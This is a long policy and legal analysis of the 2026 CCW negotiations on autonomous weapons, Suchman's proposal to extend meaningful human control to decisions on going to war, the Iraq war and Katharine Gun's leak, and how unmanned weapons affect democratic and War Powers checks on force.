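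The chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one and merely avoids terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a possible target, a program elsewhere may check it, and whichever weapon is closest may attack it. The combination can be different an hour later, so people may be unable to say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon.

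Sari also objects that the word "capable" widens the description further. Read literally, it could include a sensor merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to put equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare through the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Sari says it is unclear whether the delegates intended this.

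These are good criticisms of the drafting, though Sari accepts that a wide description is not necessarily a mistake. Under a narrow one, an army could keep the software that selects targets separate from the drones that attack them and claim that neither is an autonomous weapon. The wider description makes this harder, but lawyers would have to decide how much of the network a review should cover, and governments that dislike reviews could use the uncertainty to do very little.

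### Türkiye's reservation

States that accepted the report's wording did not all agree on its legal effect. A few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye read out a statement for the United Nations record. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also understood "must" in the text to restate existing duties, and only for states already bound by them. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so this last qualification considerably narrows what the text requires of it.

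One state's statement does not bind the others, but this one is consistent with the report, which recommends that states endorse the elements "without prejudging" the nature of any future instrument. Türkiye also called qualifiers in the recommendations essential to its agreement.

The key sentence is compatible with both of the views that Horowitz and Scharre described in 2015. If control is needed to ensure compliance with the law, one can conclude either that an attack without human control is always unlawful, or that control is just a means and a weapon that complies reliably by other means needs less of it. Austria, which says that humans must always remain in control, can therefore agree to the same sentence as Russia, which accepts that human control is important for compliance but wants each state to decide on its form.

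### The positions before the Review Conference

By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties among them, just over half. The main arguments for a treaty emerged at a preparatory meeting in September, a week after the group adopted its report.

Austria argued that technology was moving too fast for more discussion, and that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way. It added that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the issues left open after the last week of talks. Panama doubted the value of repeating ten years of talks and proposed limiting any such mandate to five days of meetings. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments.

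Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, arguing that existing law applies in full and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States did not rule out an instrument in its statement. It said the group needed several years, more sessions and specialist subgroups to work out how existing rules apply, and suggested that states share their practices voluntarily. India worried that rules would hold back legitimate research and stigmatise the technology, and pointed out that states face different security conditions. Japan and South Korea stressed that the major powers had to be involved.

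Austria's complaint about differing national interpretations is almost the same as the American complaint of 2025 about a subjective approach. Austria concludes that states need a treaty, while the United States thinks they need to clarify existing law. The American position would be more persuasive if the clarifications had not been dropped on the final night in September. But the delegates were right that details remain unsettled. For example, France and the United States both said that the group still had to work out when states should review modified weapons.

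### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. During the week, a clear majority nevertheless came to support a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

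On Friday afternoon a new version of the text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law, though few people seemed to know what a framework protocol was. Supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step, until the proposal was for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements instead of a protocol. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

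According to JURIST, the expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States therefore gave up the commitment to a treaty and any indication that the instrument would prohibit something. They may restore either during drafting, but only if nobody objects.

Accounts differ on who blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia, while Løvold and JURIST blame the United States as well. The specific objections Løvold reports from the last hours came from Russia. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. American resistance to binding rules is well documented, but it is harder to tell how far Washington would have gone without Russia.

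The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate. The Swiss have a point, because the previous mandate was only for elements and this one is for an instrument. Whether that progress is worth two years depends on Russia and the United States changing their minds, which neither has shown any sign of doing.

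### The General Assembly

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. During its 2025 session, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, which called on the CCW's members to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 156 states voted for the text in November 2025, 5 voted against and 8 abstained. The resolution is not binding, and it left the work with the CCW.

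The Assembly could start negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Løvold thinks states that want rules will now have to look outside the CCW. Some supporters of a treaty disagree. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks to another forum, which it said would deepen the divisions between states.

The precedents support both sides. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. The treaty against anti-personnel mines, which states also negotiated outside the CCW, reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack. Governments in a similar position might be as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons while Russia keeps them.

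## The argument for extending human control from weapons to the decision for war

Every text states have discussed in Geneva is about how people should control a weapon after a war has begun. An army could comply with the strictest of them while fighting a war of aggression. Its crew might check the field for tractors and ambulances, keep a radio link to the munition, and still destroy an armoured vehicle whose soldiers are defending their country against an unlawful invasion.

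Lucy Suchman (2025) thinks that control in this sense leaves out the most important decision, which is whether to go to war. In the first half of her chapter in *Il/legal War*, she restates her argument that machines cannot lawfully select human targets. In the second half, she proposes extending meaningful human control to democratic governance, so that it covers the decision to start wars as well as the use of particular weapons.

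### From the operator to the citizen

Suchman does not number her premises, but her reasoning, in the volume edited by Bächle and Bareis, runs roughly as follows:

1. People demand human control over weapons so that somebody answers for the killing.
2. An operator can answer only for how an attack happens. Other people have already decided that there will be a war, and the operator's control takes their decision for granted.
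3. Responsibility belongs to whole arrangements of people and machines, and these do not end at the edge of the armed forces.
4. So the humans whose control matters include everyone in whose name a government fights.
5. Meaningful human control should therefore include democratic control over starting wars.

The premise about arrangements comes from earlier work. In *Human–machine autonomies*, Weber and Suchman (2016) tried to strengthen the case against automated weapons by widening the unit of analysis to what Suchman now describes as a weapon system made up of both people and technology. Merel Ekelhof similarly argued that control over an air strike is spread among planners, analysts and lawyers. Suchman extends the analysis further, to the politicians who order a war and the institutions that profit from it.

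The argument is weakest where it extends to ordinary citizens. Taxpayers are in some sense part of the arrangement, but so is the company that makes tyres for the army's lorries, and contributing to a war does not give anyone control over it or a right to control it. The case for including citizens rests mostly on the words "in whose name". A government that kills on behalf of its citizens claims their authority, and people can reasonably expect a say in what others do on their authority. This is a good argument, but it is a familiar one for democracy and hardly needs a theory about people and machines.

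It also leaves out the people under attack, who have the most at stake and whom the attacking government does not represent. Suchman relies on international law to protect them, so her proposal needs courts and the United Nations as well as voters.

### Three demands

The conclusion contains three demands, and someone could accept one without the others:

- **Accountability for war crimes.** Institutions should be able to hold the people who commit them to account.
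- **Democratic control over starting wars.** Citizens should be able to prevent an illegal war and make leaders answer for starting one.
- **Demilitarisation.** States should dismantle the structures that have an interest in continuing war, and put more into diplomacy.

Accountability for war crimes is closest to the original standard, since the advocacy group Article 36 already asked for accountability in 2013. It does not depend on democracy, because an international court can try an officer from any kind of state. Democratic control over starting wars is the part that extends the standard, and the argument's premises support it most directly.

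Extending human control to the decision for war would not necessarily lead to demilitarisation. A well-informed electorate in a country that fears invasion might vote to keep its weapons or add more. Suchman argues separately that armies automate because they expect war to get faster, that automation makes it faster still, and that the resulting arms race benefits those who have invested in it. This plausibly explains some of the incentives, but it does not address how a small country should deal with a hostile neighbour.

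There is also some tension in Suchman's use of the word "control". She sees the belief that reason and control can govern military operations as part of the problem, yet proposes more control as the remedy. On the most charitable reading, she distrusts control that stays inside the armed forces and wants it to come from outside them.

Suchman also asks whether meaningful human control might include refusing to deploy a weapon at all because the war is illegal. This refusal would be broader than the freedom Shany and Shereshevsky value, which is a soldier's freedom to spare a particular enemy whom the law permits them to kill. It would cover the whole war, including attacks that obey every rule about targets. Suchman does not answer the question or say who would be entitled to refuse.

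### Katharine Gun's leak

Suchman's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun was then a 28-year-old Mandarin linguist at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. On 31 January that year, she received an email from Frank Koza, an official at its American counterpart, the National Security Agency. According to Just Security's *Iraq 'Dirty Tricks' Tale Gets Star Treatment, But Big Questions Remain* (2019), Koza wanted help with a "surge" of spying on UN Security Council members Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria and Guinea, with extra attention to Pakistan, to collect anything that might give American policymakers "an edge". Washington and London wanted a second resolution that would clearly authorise force, and these countries' votes could decide whether it passed.

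Suchman describes the plan as bugging and blackmail. The passages Just Security quotes do not mention blackmail, but Gun said in an interview, Salon's *I never set out to be a whistleblower* (2019), that she took the email to mean blackmail, bribery or threats. She leaked it, and the Observer published the story on 2 March. Gun confessed because she could not bear to see her colleagues questioned. Prosecutors charged her in November under the Official Secrets Act. She planned to argue necessity, that the leak was justified because it might have saved lives by stopping an illegal war.

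In February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence and the case ended. Suchman writes that the government dropped it after Gun's lawyer threatened to put the legal basis of the war on trial. Gun gives a similar account in Declassified UK, saying the charges were dropped within a day of her lawyers requesting the legal advice that the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had given the prime minister, Tony Blair.

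The official explanation, however, is that prosecutors had decided to drop the case before the request arrived on 24 February, because they could no longer disprove the necessity defence. Harriet Harman, the solicitor general, read the House of Commons a statement to this effect from the director of public prosecutions (Hansard, 2004). She added that Goldsmith had discussed the evidence with the foreign secretary on 14 February, which fits this timing. But prosecutors had expected a necessity defence before they charged Gun, and Harman would not say what had changed. According to Declassified UK, the former chief prosecutor later gave national security as the reason for dropping the case. Suchman's version may be right, but the order of events does not establish it.

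Suchman also quotes Gun as telling a police officer, "I work for the British people." The Spectator Australia attributes the line to *Official Secrets*, the 2019 film about the case. Gun told Salon that the film shows her discussing the email with colleagues, which never happened, so the quote may not be her exact words. Suchman's argument relies on the idea behind it, that Gun was part of the machinery of war and considered herself answerable to the public as well as to the government that employed her.

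The leak's effect is also hard to measure. The New Statesman reports that it led Mexico, among others, to distance itself from a second resolution. But the draft already had little support in the Council on 27 February, three days before the Observer's story, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot. On 10 March President Chirac said France would vote against it in any case. The United States and Britain gave up on the resolution and invaded without it.

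Whistleblowing is not a dependable form of democratic control either. Roughly 100 people at GCHQ received the email, according to Salon, and Gun is the only one known to have leaked it.

### Did democracy fail, or was it misinformed?

Suchman presents the invasion as a case of militarism defeating worldwide public opposition. Millions marched against the war on 15 February 2003. But Congress had voted overwhelmingly to authorise force in October 2002, and the House of Commons voted for the war on 18 March 2003, sixteen days after the Observer's story. Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public Support* (2023) reports that between 55 and 68 per cent of Americans favoured military action in the months before the invasion.

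A defender of Suchman's account could argue that these majorities were misinformed. In October 2002, 66 per cent of Americans wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had helped the terrorists who attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. That month, 65 per cent thought he was close to having nuclear weapons, and a further 14 per cent said he already had them. Pew concludes that support for the war rested at least partly on falsehoods.

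The truth might not have changed the result. In January 2002, before President Bush began making the public case for war, 73 per cent of Americans already favoured using force to remove Saddam. Some people may have believed the false claims because they already wanted the war.

British members of Parliament were misinformed about how certain the threat from Iraq's weapons was. JURIST's *UK entry into Iraq War not justified* (2016) reports that the Iraq Inquiry found the government had presented this threat "with a certainty that was not justified". The inquiry did not accuse Blair of deliberately misleading Parliament, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq war plan 'wholly inadequate,' UK report finds after 7-year inquiry*, and it did not rule on whether the war was legal.

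MPs also saw Goldsmith's conclusion but not how he had reached it. In January he gave Blair draft advice that the existing resolution, 1441, would not by itself authorise force. By 27 February he thought there was a "reasonable case" for relying on it, though a further resolution would be safer. He sent Blair his formal advice on 7 March. On 17 March, the day before the vote, he publicly set out why he believed the war was lawful, but the full advice stayed confidential.

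Even so, MPs had plenty of reasons for doubt. The chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, had reported on 14 February that his team had found no weapons of mass destruction, and on 7 March that the remaining work would take months. The head of the UN's nuclear agency had found no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear activities. On 26 February, 199 MPs supported an amendment calling the case for war "as yet unproven". In Restless Network's *Tony Blair's Whistle Blower Still Has Questions*, Gun says her father was appalled when he read the leaked email online in Taiwan, and she asks why MPs were not.

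So Parliament was partly misinformed and partly failed to act on what it knew. This supports a narrower conclusion than Suchman's. The elected institutions approved the war, but without the information that would have made their approval meaningful. Roff and Moyes make the same complaint about a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to.

### What control would require of a public

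Suchman quotes Horowitz and Scharre's three conditions for controlling a weapon but does not work out the equivalent for a society. The table lists four conditions that recur in the debate about weapons and what each would mean for citizens and their representatives.

| Condition | For an operator | For a public and its representatives | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Knows the target, the weapon and the surroundings | Know the evidence of a threat, the legal advice and the likely costs | Yes, but governments keep much of it secret |
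| Time | Can consider the target before the strike | Can debate before the government commits forces | Yes, but a long debate may still come too late |
| Power to intervene | Can refuse or call off an attack | Can refuse a war and later end it | Partly, because ending a war is harder |
| Accountability | Answers for the attack | Make leaders answer for the war | Only if the roles change |

An MP who sees only a government's summary of secret intelligence is in much the same position as an analyst who sees only the output of a targeting program. Nobody could expect 60 million people to read raw intelligence, so a public needs something closer to Horowitz and Scharre's "adequate" information than to ICRAC's "full" awareness. This might mean letting some representatives who are independent of the government examine the evidence and tell the others how strong it is.

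An operator may have twenty seconds to decide, while Americans had more than a year to discuss Iraq, but the timing of a discussion matters more than its length. Without a collective discussion among senior ministers, Blair agreed on 17 January to send a division with three combat brigades, and he approved the military plan five days before the Commons voted. MPs could still refuse, but by then refusal meant pulling out of an allied operation that was about to begin. Public deference can make this worse. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey, 2025) finds that Americans deferred more to the president at the beginning of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so they were less inclined to question the government while the most important decisions were still open.

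The British Parliament had a real but limited power to intervene. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, wanted a plan for staying out of the fighting if Labour MPs would not support it. But the United States intended to invade anyway, so a vote against the war could only have kept Britain out. Once the war had started, public opinion had much less effect. In January 2007 Americans opposed sending more troops by 61 to 31 per cent, but Bush sent more than 20,000. The last large American contingent left Iraq in December 2011.

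An operator who controls an attack has to answer for it, but voters could not answer for a war in the same way, because no court can try an electorate and the secret ballot conceals which voters supported the war. If the purpose of human control is to ensure that somebody answers for the killing, giving the decision to everyone could defeat that purpose. It would be better to give the operator's role to ministers and legislators, since they decide under their own names, and to have them answer to citizens. Elections alone are a weak way to hold them to account. In 2004, 51 per cent of American voters still approved of the decision to go to war in Iraq, and President Bush won re-election.

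Horowitz and Scharre's condition that weapons be tested has no real equivalent in the decision for war, because a country cannot try out a war the way engineers can repeatedly test a weapon before an army uses it.

### Does the idea stretch the concept too far?

"Meaningful human control" is useful in treaty talks partly because it is fairly narrow. The ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that supporters and opponents of the weapons both accepted the need for some human control over the weapons' critical functions. States can write a rule about who selects a target much more easily than one about whether a society is democratic enough.

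Widening the concept could also make it useless for distinguishing autonomous weapons from other weapons. If meaningful human control requires a lawful and democratic war, a soldier who carefully aims a rifle in an illegal war lacks it. A government might exploit the wider meaning by arguing that a vote in parliament made up for poor control over its drones.

Suchman would reject that last argument because she wants democratic control in addition to control over weapons. She calls the existing demand for control over weapons vital to limiting further automation. Her question about the wider frame can also be read as criticizing what the Geneva talks leave out, without suggesting that diplomats should put democracy into a weapons treaty.

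The objection is still right about the name. It would be clearer to keep "meaningful human control" for weapons and call control over the decision for war "democratic control of force." Suchman's substantive claims would survive this change but lose some rhetorical force, since a government that has promised to keep humans in control of its weapons might be embarrassed to hear that its citizens have no control over its wars.

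### Why the law separates the war from the way it is fought

International law treats the decision to go to war separately from the use of weapons in it. The law on resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs when a state may go to war. International humanitarian law, or *jus in bello*, binds everyone who fights, whoever started the war. If an invading army and a defending army use the same type of loitering munition, their crews have the same duties to spare civilians.

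Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, explains why the law on going to war is kept separate from the law on how wars are fought in the Lieber Institute's *Will the Separation Between Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Survive* (2024). Nearly everyone who fights claims to have a just cause. If the rules depended on who was right, the two sides would never agree during the war on who had to follow which rules. Civilians and prisoners also need protection from both armies, and it is not their fault if their government started the war. According to the ICRC's *Same IHL applies to all warring parties*, the separation matters even more when a conflict is highly polarised. *The equal application of the laws of war* calls unequal rules "unsound in conception" and impossible to implement effectively.

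The separation can produce results that many people find offensive. Sassòli points out that if Ukrainian forces defend every house in a village, Russian forces may attack every house without violating humanitarian law, even though Russia's invasion is illegal. He thinks people who reject the separation also tend to overlook violations by the side they support, citing the treatment of Russian prisoners in Ukraine.

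This is a serious problem for Suchman if meaningful human control becomes a rule of humanitarian law and requires the war itself to be legal. The invading crew would then fail the standard however carefully it checked the field, so it would have less reason to check, and the farmer on the tractor would be in more danger.

But Suchman can ask for more accountability for leaders without changing the duties of soldiers. A prime minister could answer for starting an illegal war while a crew answers separately for whether it attacked an ambulance. The law on starting wars and the law on fighting them already apply to the same war, and keeping them separate does not require anyone to ignore either. Her main complaint, that debates about weapons leave aside the war's legality, is compatible with that separation.

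Her suggestion about refusing to deploy a weapon is harder to reconcile with the separation, because it would encourage soldiers to act on a judgement about the war itself. McMahan, in *Morality, Law, and the Relation Between Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello*, explains that the traditional doctrine treats combatants as moral equals whether or not their war is just, which requires the two sets of rules to be independent. He is a leading critic of that moral equality and holds that soldiers do wrong by fighting in an unjust war. One can agree with him and still want the law to protect and restrain both sides equally. A right to refuse would fit this position, as long as soldiers who do not refuse remain bound by the same rules as before.

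Some lawyers doubt that the separation needs to be absolute. The Lieber Institute's *The Separation Between the Jus in Bello and the Jus ad Bellum* calls it curious that lawyers readily let humanitarian law interact with human rights and environmental law but insist on keeping it apart from the law on resort to force. Sassòli himself accepts that an aggressor may no longer have the traditional right to stop and search neutral ships. But this exception is limited, and it removes a privilege from the aggressor without removing anyone's protection.

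### When a majority supports an unlawful war

Democratic control does not guarantee that a war is lawful. If the invasion of Iraq was illegal, as Suchman and many lawyers believe, then most Americans supported an illegal war in 2003. The war might have started sooner if voters had had more direct control.

Suchman can reply that she wants both legality and democratic consent, so a majority could stop a lawful war but could not authorise an unlawful one. This answers the objection, but it would let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block most wars that are not in self-defence, since the Council has to authorise them and each permanent member has a veto. In March 2003 Straw advised Blair to take the "Kosovo route", recalling that NATO countries had intervened in Kosovo in 1999 without asking the Council to vote on a resolution that Russia would have vetoed. People who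 think the Kosovo intervention was right will not want legality, as the Council decides it, to be an absolute condition, though those who think it made Iraq easier to justify might accept the condition.

Suchman also draws on the American philosopher Judith Butler to explain how publics come to support wars. In *Frames of War (Introduction to the Paperback Edition)*, which the website Phildoc reproduces, Butler argues that images and reports of a war help determine what the audience will treat as real and whose deaths will seem like losses. Governments can influence this by restricting what journalists show or letting them report only from alongside the troops. Viewers who see a war mostly through missile cameras are in effect looking at it from the attacker's side.

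Applied to the majority of 2003, this suggests that people may consent without being in a position to judge. Their situation is quite close to that of someone looking at a targeting screen that highlights a single building, because in both cases somebody else has already decided what the person will consider.

Anyone who loses a vote can claim that the majority was misled by framing, so a fair test has to look at something other than how people voted. The false belief about 11 September is good evidence that people were misled because it concerned a matter of fact. A preference for removing a dictator, held by someone who knew the facts, would not be evidence of this.

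Frames also have limits, and Butler does not claim otherwise. Butler thinks the spread of photographs from Abu Ghraib prison, where American soldiers abused Iraqi detainees, helped cause a public outcry. Pew's surveys are consistent with this. In May 2004, after the photographs appeared, the share of Americans who thought the military effort was going at least fairly well fell below half for the first time. The killing of four American contractors that March probably contributed too.

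Butler's claim that "there is no non-criminal war" is less useful to Suchman. Butler reasons that a legal war would need weapons whose destruction people can control, that war always escapes this control and kills civilians, and that nobody can draw a stable line between permissible harm and crime. The claim is wrong as a statement of the law, which permits some attacks that attackers know will kill civilians, though Butler's point is that this permission is itself suspect. But a line can be hard to draw in some cases and clear in others, such as the deliberate bombing of a hospital full of patients. If every war were equally criminal, it would make little sense to object that the Iraq war in particular was illegal, or to ask a court to separate lawful attacks from war crimes. Butler's claim therefore supports demilitarisation but undermines Suchman's two legal demands, and she could drop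 it while keeping the account of framing.

### States without democratic control

Many of the states that matter most for autonomous weapons are not democracies. If meaningful human control required a democratic decision for war, Chinese or Russian operators could never have it, whatever they knew about their targets. Their governments would not sign a treaty with that requirement. Democracies might also worry about binding themselves while their opponents remained free to act quickly.

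Keeping the two standards separate deals with the treaty problem. Any army can meet a rule about control over weapons, and the ban on aggressive war applies to every state, whatever its form of government. Democratic control would remain a demand that citizens make of their own governments. Suchman directs this demand mostly at the United States. She describes it as the world's dominant military power and thinks its citizens demonstrably lack democratic control over foreign policy.

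This does not help people who cannot make such a demand safely. Russians who opposed the invasion of Ukraine had no realistic chance of voting out the government responsible, and some went to prison for protesting. For them, the protection Suchman wants would have to come from institutions outside their country that can prevent or punish aggression. Russia has a veto in the most powerful of these, the UN Security Council, as do the United States and Britain, which led the invasion of Iraq.

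## How removing soldiers from combat affects democratic checks on force

Russia's citizens cannot vote out their government, but it still needed hundreds of thousands of people to fight for it in Ukraine. A government that fights with machines needs fewer people. Critics of unmanned weapons think this weakens democratic control of force even where elections are free. Voters may tolerate a war more easily if none of their own soldiers die in it, laws that limit a war when troops are in danger may stop applying, and machines may carry out orders that soldiers would refuse.

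Remotely piloted drones already keep their crews out of danger, so the worries about voters and laws mostly apply to them as well as to autonomous weapons. The worry about refusal is new with autonomous weapons, because a drone crew can still refuse an illegal order. It is also the least tested. Researchers have run experiments on voters, and presidents have put their legal arguments on record, but the claim that machines would make illegal orders easier to carry out rests mainly on reasoning.

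### The political cost of casualties

The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as American casualties rose, most steeply early in each war. Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, draws on this kind of sensitivity to casualties to warn that politicians who never have to send a condolence letter will stop treating war as a weighty decision.

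Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested whether voters are more willing to support an attack when drones carry it out. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to imagine being secretary of defense and choose between two planned attacks, five times. The attacks varied randomly in six respects, including the weapon, the chance of success and the risk to civilians. People chose drones more often than ground troops. But the weapon mattered less than a high risk to civilians or a good chance of success, and people showed no significant preference for drones over crewed aircraft, perhaps because Americans already regard their pilots as fairly safe.

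In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke wrote a mock news story about a planned attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each reader learned that either drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers would carry it out, then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, the odds of a more favourable rating were 21 per cent lower for ground troops than for drones, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. After adjustment for party, age and other characteristics, they were 28 per cent lower. If 40 per cent of those who read about drones had chosen the highest rating, the adjusted figure would imply about 32 per cent among those who read about ground troops. The gap was somewhat larger among 1,202 people recruited online.

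Readers expected more American casualties with ground troops than with drones, but about the same chance of success and the same harm to civilians. This suggests that they preferred drones because drones keep soldiers safe, although readers of the drone story had been told that no American personnel would be at risk. Many people supported the attack whatever the weapon, and Walsh and Schulzke doubt that such a modest difference in support would decide whether the country goes to war.

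Walsh later cast doubt on even this effect. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) pointed out that leaders may choose drones precisely where ground troops would be in most danger. People who read about a drone strike may therefore be reacting to what the choice of weapon suggests about the mission. When McDonald and Walsh led participants in three new experiments to believe that the weather had determined the choice, support for drones and for ground troops no longer differed.

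These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that drones make the public eager for war, but weaker evidence about how wars end. They all asked about an attack that had not happened yet, whereas Mueller studied support that fell as real deaths accumulated. A mock news story cannot test whether a war fought by machines would be easier to continue. It might be, even if it is no easier to start, because the deaths that eventually turned voters against Vietnam would never occur.

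The usual reply is that democracies have fought wars with heavy casualties anyway. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq all had considerable support at first, and in Iraq some Americans wanted to continue so that earlier losses would not be in vain. The sociologist James Burk found that support for the intervention in Somalia was already falling before the 1993 battle that killed 18 American soldiers, which is often credited with ending that support. Casualties clearly do not reliably restrain democracies from using force. But it is hard to identify wars that leaders decided against because they feared casualties, so the record of wars fought understates whatever restraint there was.

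Leaders' beliefs about public opinion may matter more here than public opinion itself. Walsh and Schulzke cite several scholars who think American officials have overestimated how badly the public reacts to casualties. NATO fought over Kosovo in 1999 without ground troops, partly in the hope of avoiding casualties altogether. If officials hold back because they exaggerate how voters will react, unmanned weapons could make them more willing to use force, even though voters hardly care which weapons they use. The experiments did not test officials, so they do not rule out this version of Singer's argument.

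### Whether autonomy changes the political cost

An autonomous weapon is no safer for its crew than a remotely piloted drone. It could reduce casualties further only by doing jobs that remotely piloted drones cannot do, such as replacing infantry or fighting where the enemy jams radio links.

Lethal force may also be less popular when it is fully autonomous. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents considered six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and how much a human decided. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Respondents were otherwise fairly permissive, and those who thought AI was generally beneficial tended to approve of its military uses.

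Opposition to autonomous weapons can change, however. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in a similar way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. A government that persuaded people its weapons were accurate might therefore overcome some of their reluctance.

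*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative American sample. The more autonomous a drone was, the less people blamed its operator when an error killed civilians. That is reasonable if the operator had less control. It would be bad for democratic accountability only if the blame disappeared instead of moving to the commander or politician who sent the weapon, and we cannot tell which happens from blame on the operator alone.

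### A war without "hostilities"

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, after the long undeclared war in Vietnam. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) explains how it works. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report this to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress has not authorised the operation within 60 days of the report, the president must withdraw the forces. The deadline applies even if Congress never votes, which matters because a president can veto a resolution to end a war, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

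The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". A House committee wrote in 1973 that the word was somewhat broader than "armed conflict" and included confrontations in which nobody had fired yet. Two years later, the executive branch told Congress that it understood the word to mean that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. Taken literally, under this definition a military is never in hostilities if it attacks only people who cannot shoot back, because an exchange of fire requires two sides.

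President Obama came close to this position in 2011, when American forces took part in NATO's air campaign in Libya for more than 60 days. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, defended the decision to carry on. Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser, and he told a Senate committee that four facts together kept the operation below the level of hostilities:

- The mission was limited. American forces mostly supported their NATO allies, under a UN mandate to protect civilians.
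- American forces were in little danger. They had suffered no casualties and were not exchanging fire with the enemy.
- The conflict was unlikely to escalate, partly because there were no American ground troops.
- The means were limited. The United States mainly provided intelligence and refuelling, along with some strikes on air defences and by Predator drones.

The safety of American troops therefore supported two of the four points. Koh added that the conclusion might have been different if any of the four had been absent, so he was not claiming that drone strikes never count as hostilities. According to The American Prospect, Senator Bob Corker replied that, by this reasoning, "we could drop a nuclear bomb on Tripoli" without being involved in hostilities. This is unfair to Koh, because his argument also relied on the military means being limited, and a nuclear bomb is not.

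A better objection is that Koh (2011) accepted in his written answers, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*, that American forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya for the purposes of international law. If hostilities is the broader term, as the House committee said, it is hard to see how an armed conflict could exist without hostilities. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on the law, also disagreed with the position Obama adopted. The law professor Robert Chesney told The Washington Times (2011) that "wholly one-sided warfare" was a novelty for a law written in the 1970s.

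### The boat strikes of 2025

The Trump administration's argument relied much more heavily on the safety of American forces. In September 2025, it began bombing boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs. According to the Daily Herald, it notified Congress on 4 September, which started the 60-day period. Around the time that period ended, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, told lawmakers that the strikes could continue.

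A senior official gave the reason in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. The law, the official said, applies to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger Americans. The argument can be set out like this:

1. The 60-day limit applies only to hostilities.
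2. There are hostilities only if American personnel are in danger.
3. Drones can kill people on a boat without putting any American in danger.
4. So the limit does not apply to the strikes.

This argument does not depend on how many people the strikes kill or how long they continue, so Corker's remark about the nuclear bomb fits it much better than it fitted Koh's. Just Security adds that the administration had reported the first strike, in September, to Congress, which it would have had to do only if the strike counted as hostilities. The administration had apparently changed its position on this kind of strike by November.

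The weakest premise is that "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution require danger to Americans. It has some basis in the law's history, since Koh argued that Congress in 1973 was mainly worried about the safety of American forces. The administration also cited legal opinions from the Reagan and Clinton years (Roll Call, 2025). But concern for soldiers does not show that Congress wanted presidents to be free to attack people who could not strike back.

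If the premise is right, autonomous weapons will satisfy it at least as easily as drones do. But the loophole already exists, and presidents have avoided the deadline even when American soldiers were dying. The table is based on Koh's testimony and the account in Just Security.

| Operation | Danger to American forces | What the executive argued |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1983 | Four marines killed and dozens wounded in repeated attacks | There were no hostilities |
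| Grenada, 1983 | Nearly 20 killed | It did not acknowledge that hostilities had begun |
| Somalia, 1993 | More than two dozen soldiers killed | Intermittent fighting does not require withdrawal |
| Libya, 2011 | No casualties | The operation was too limited |
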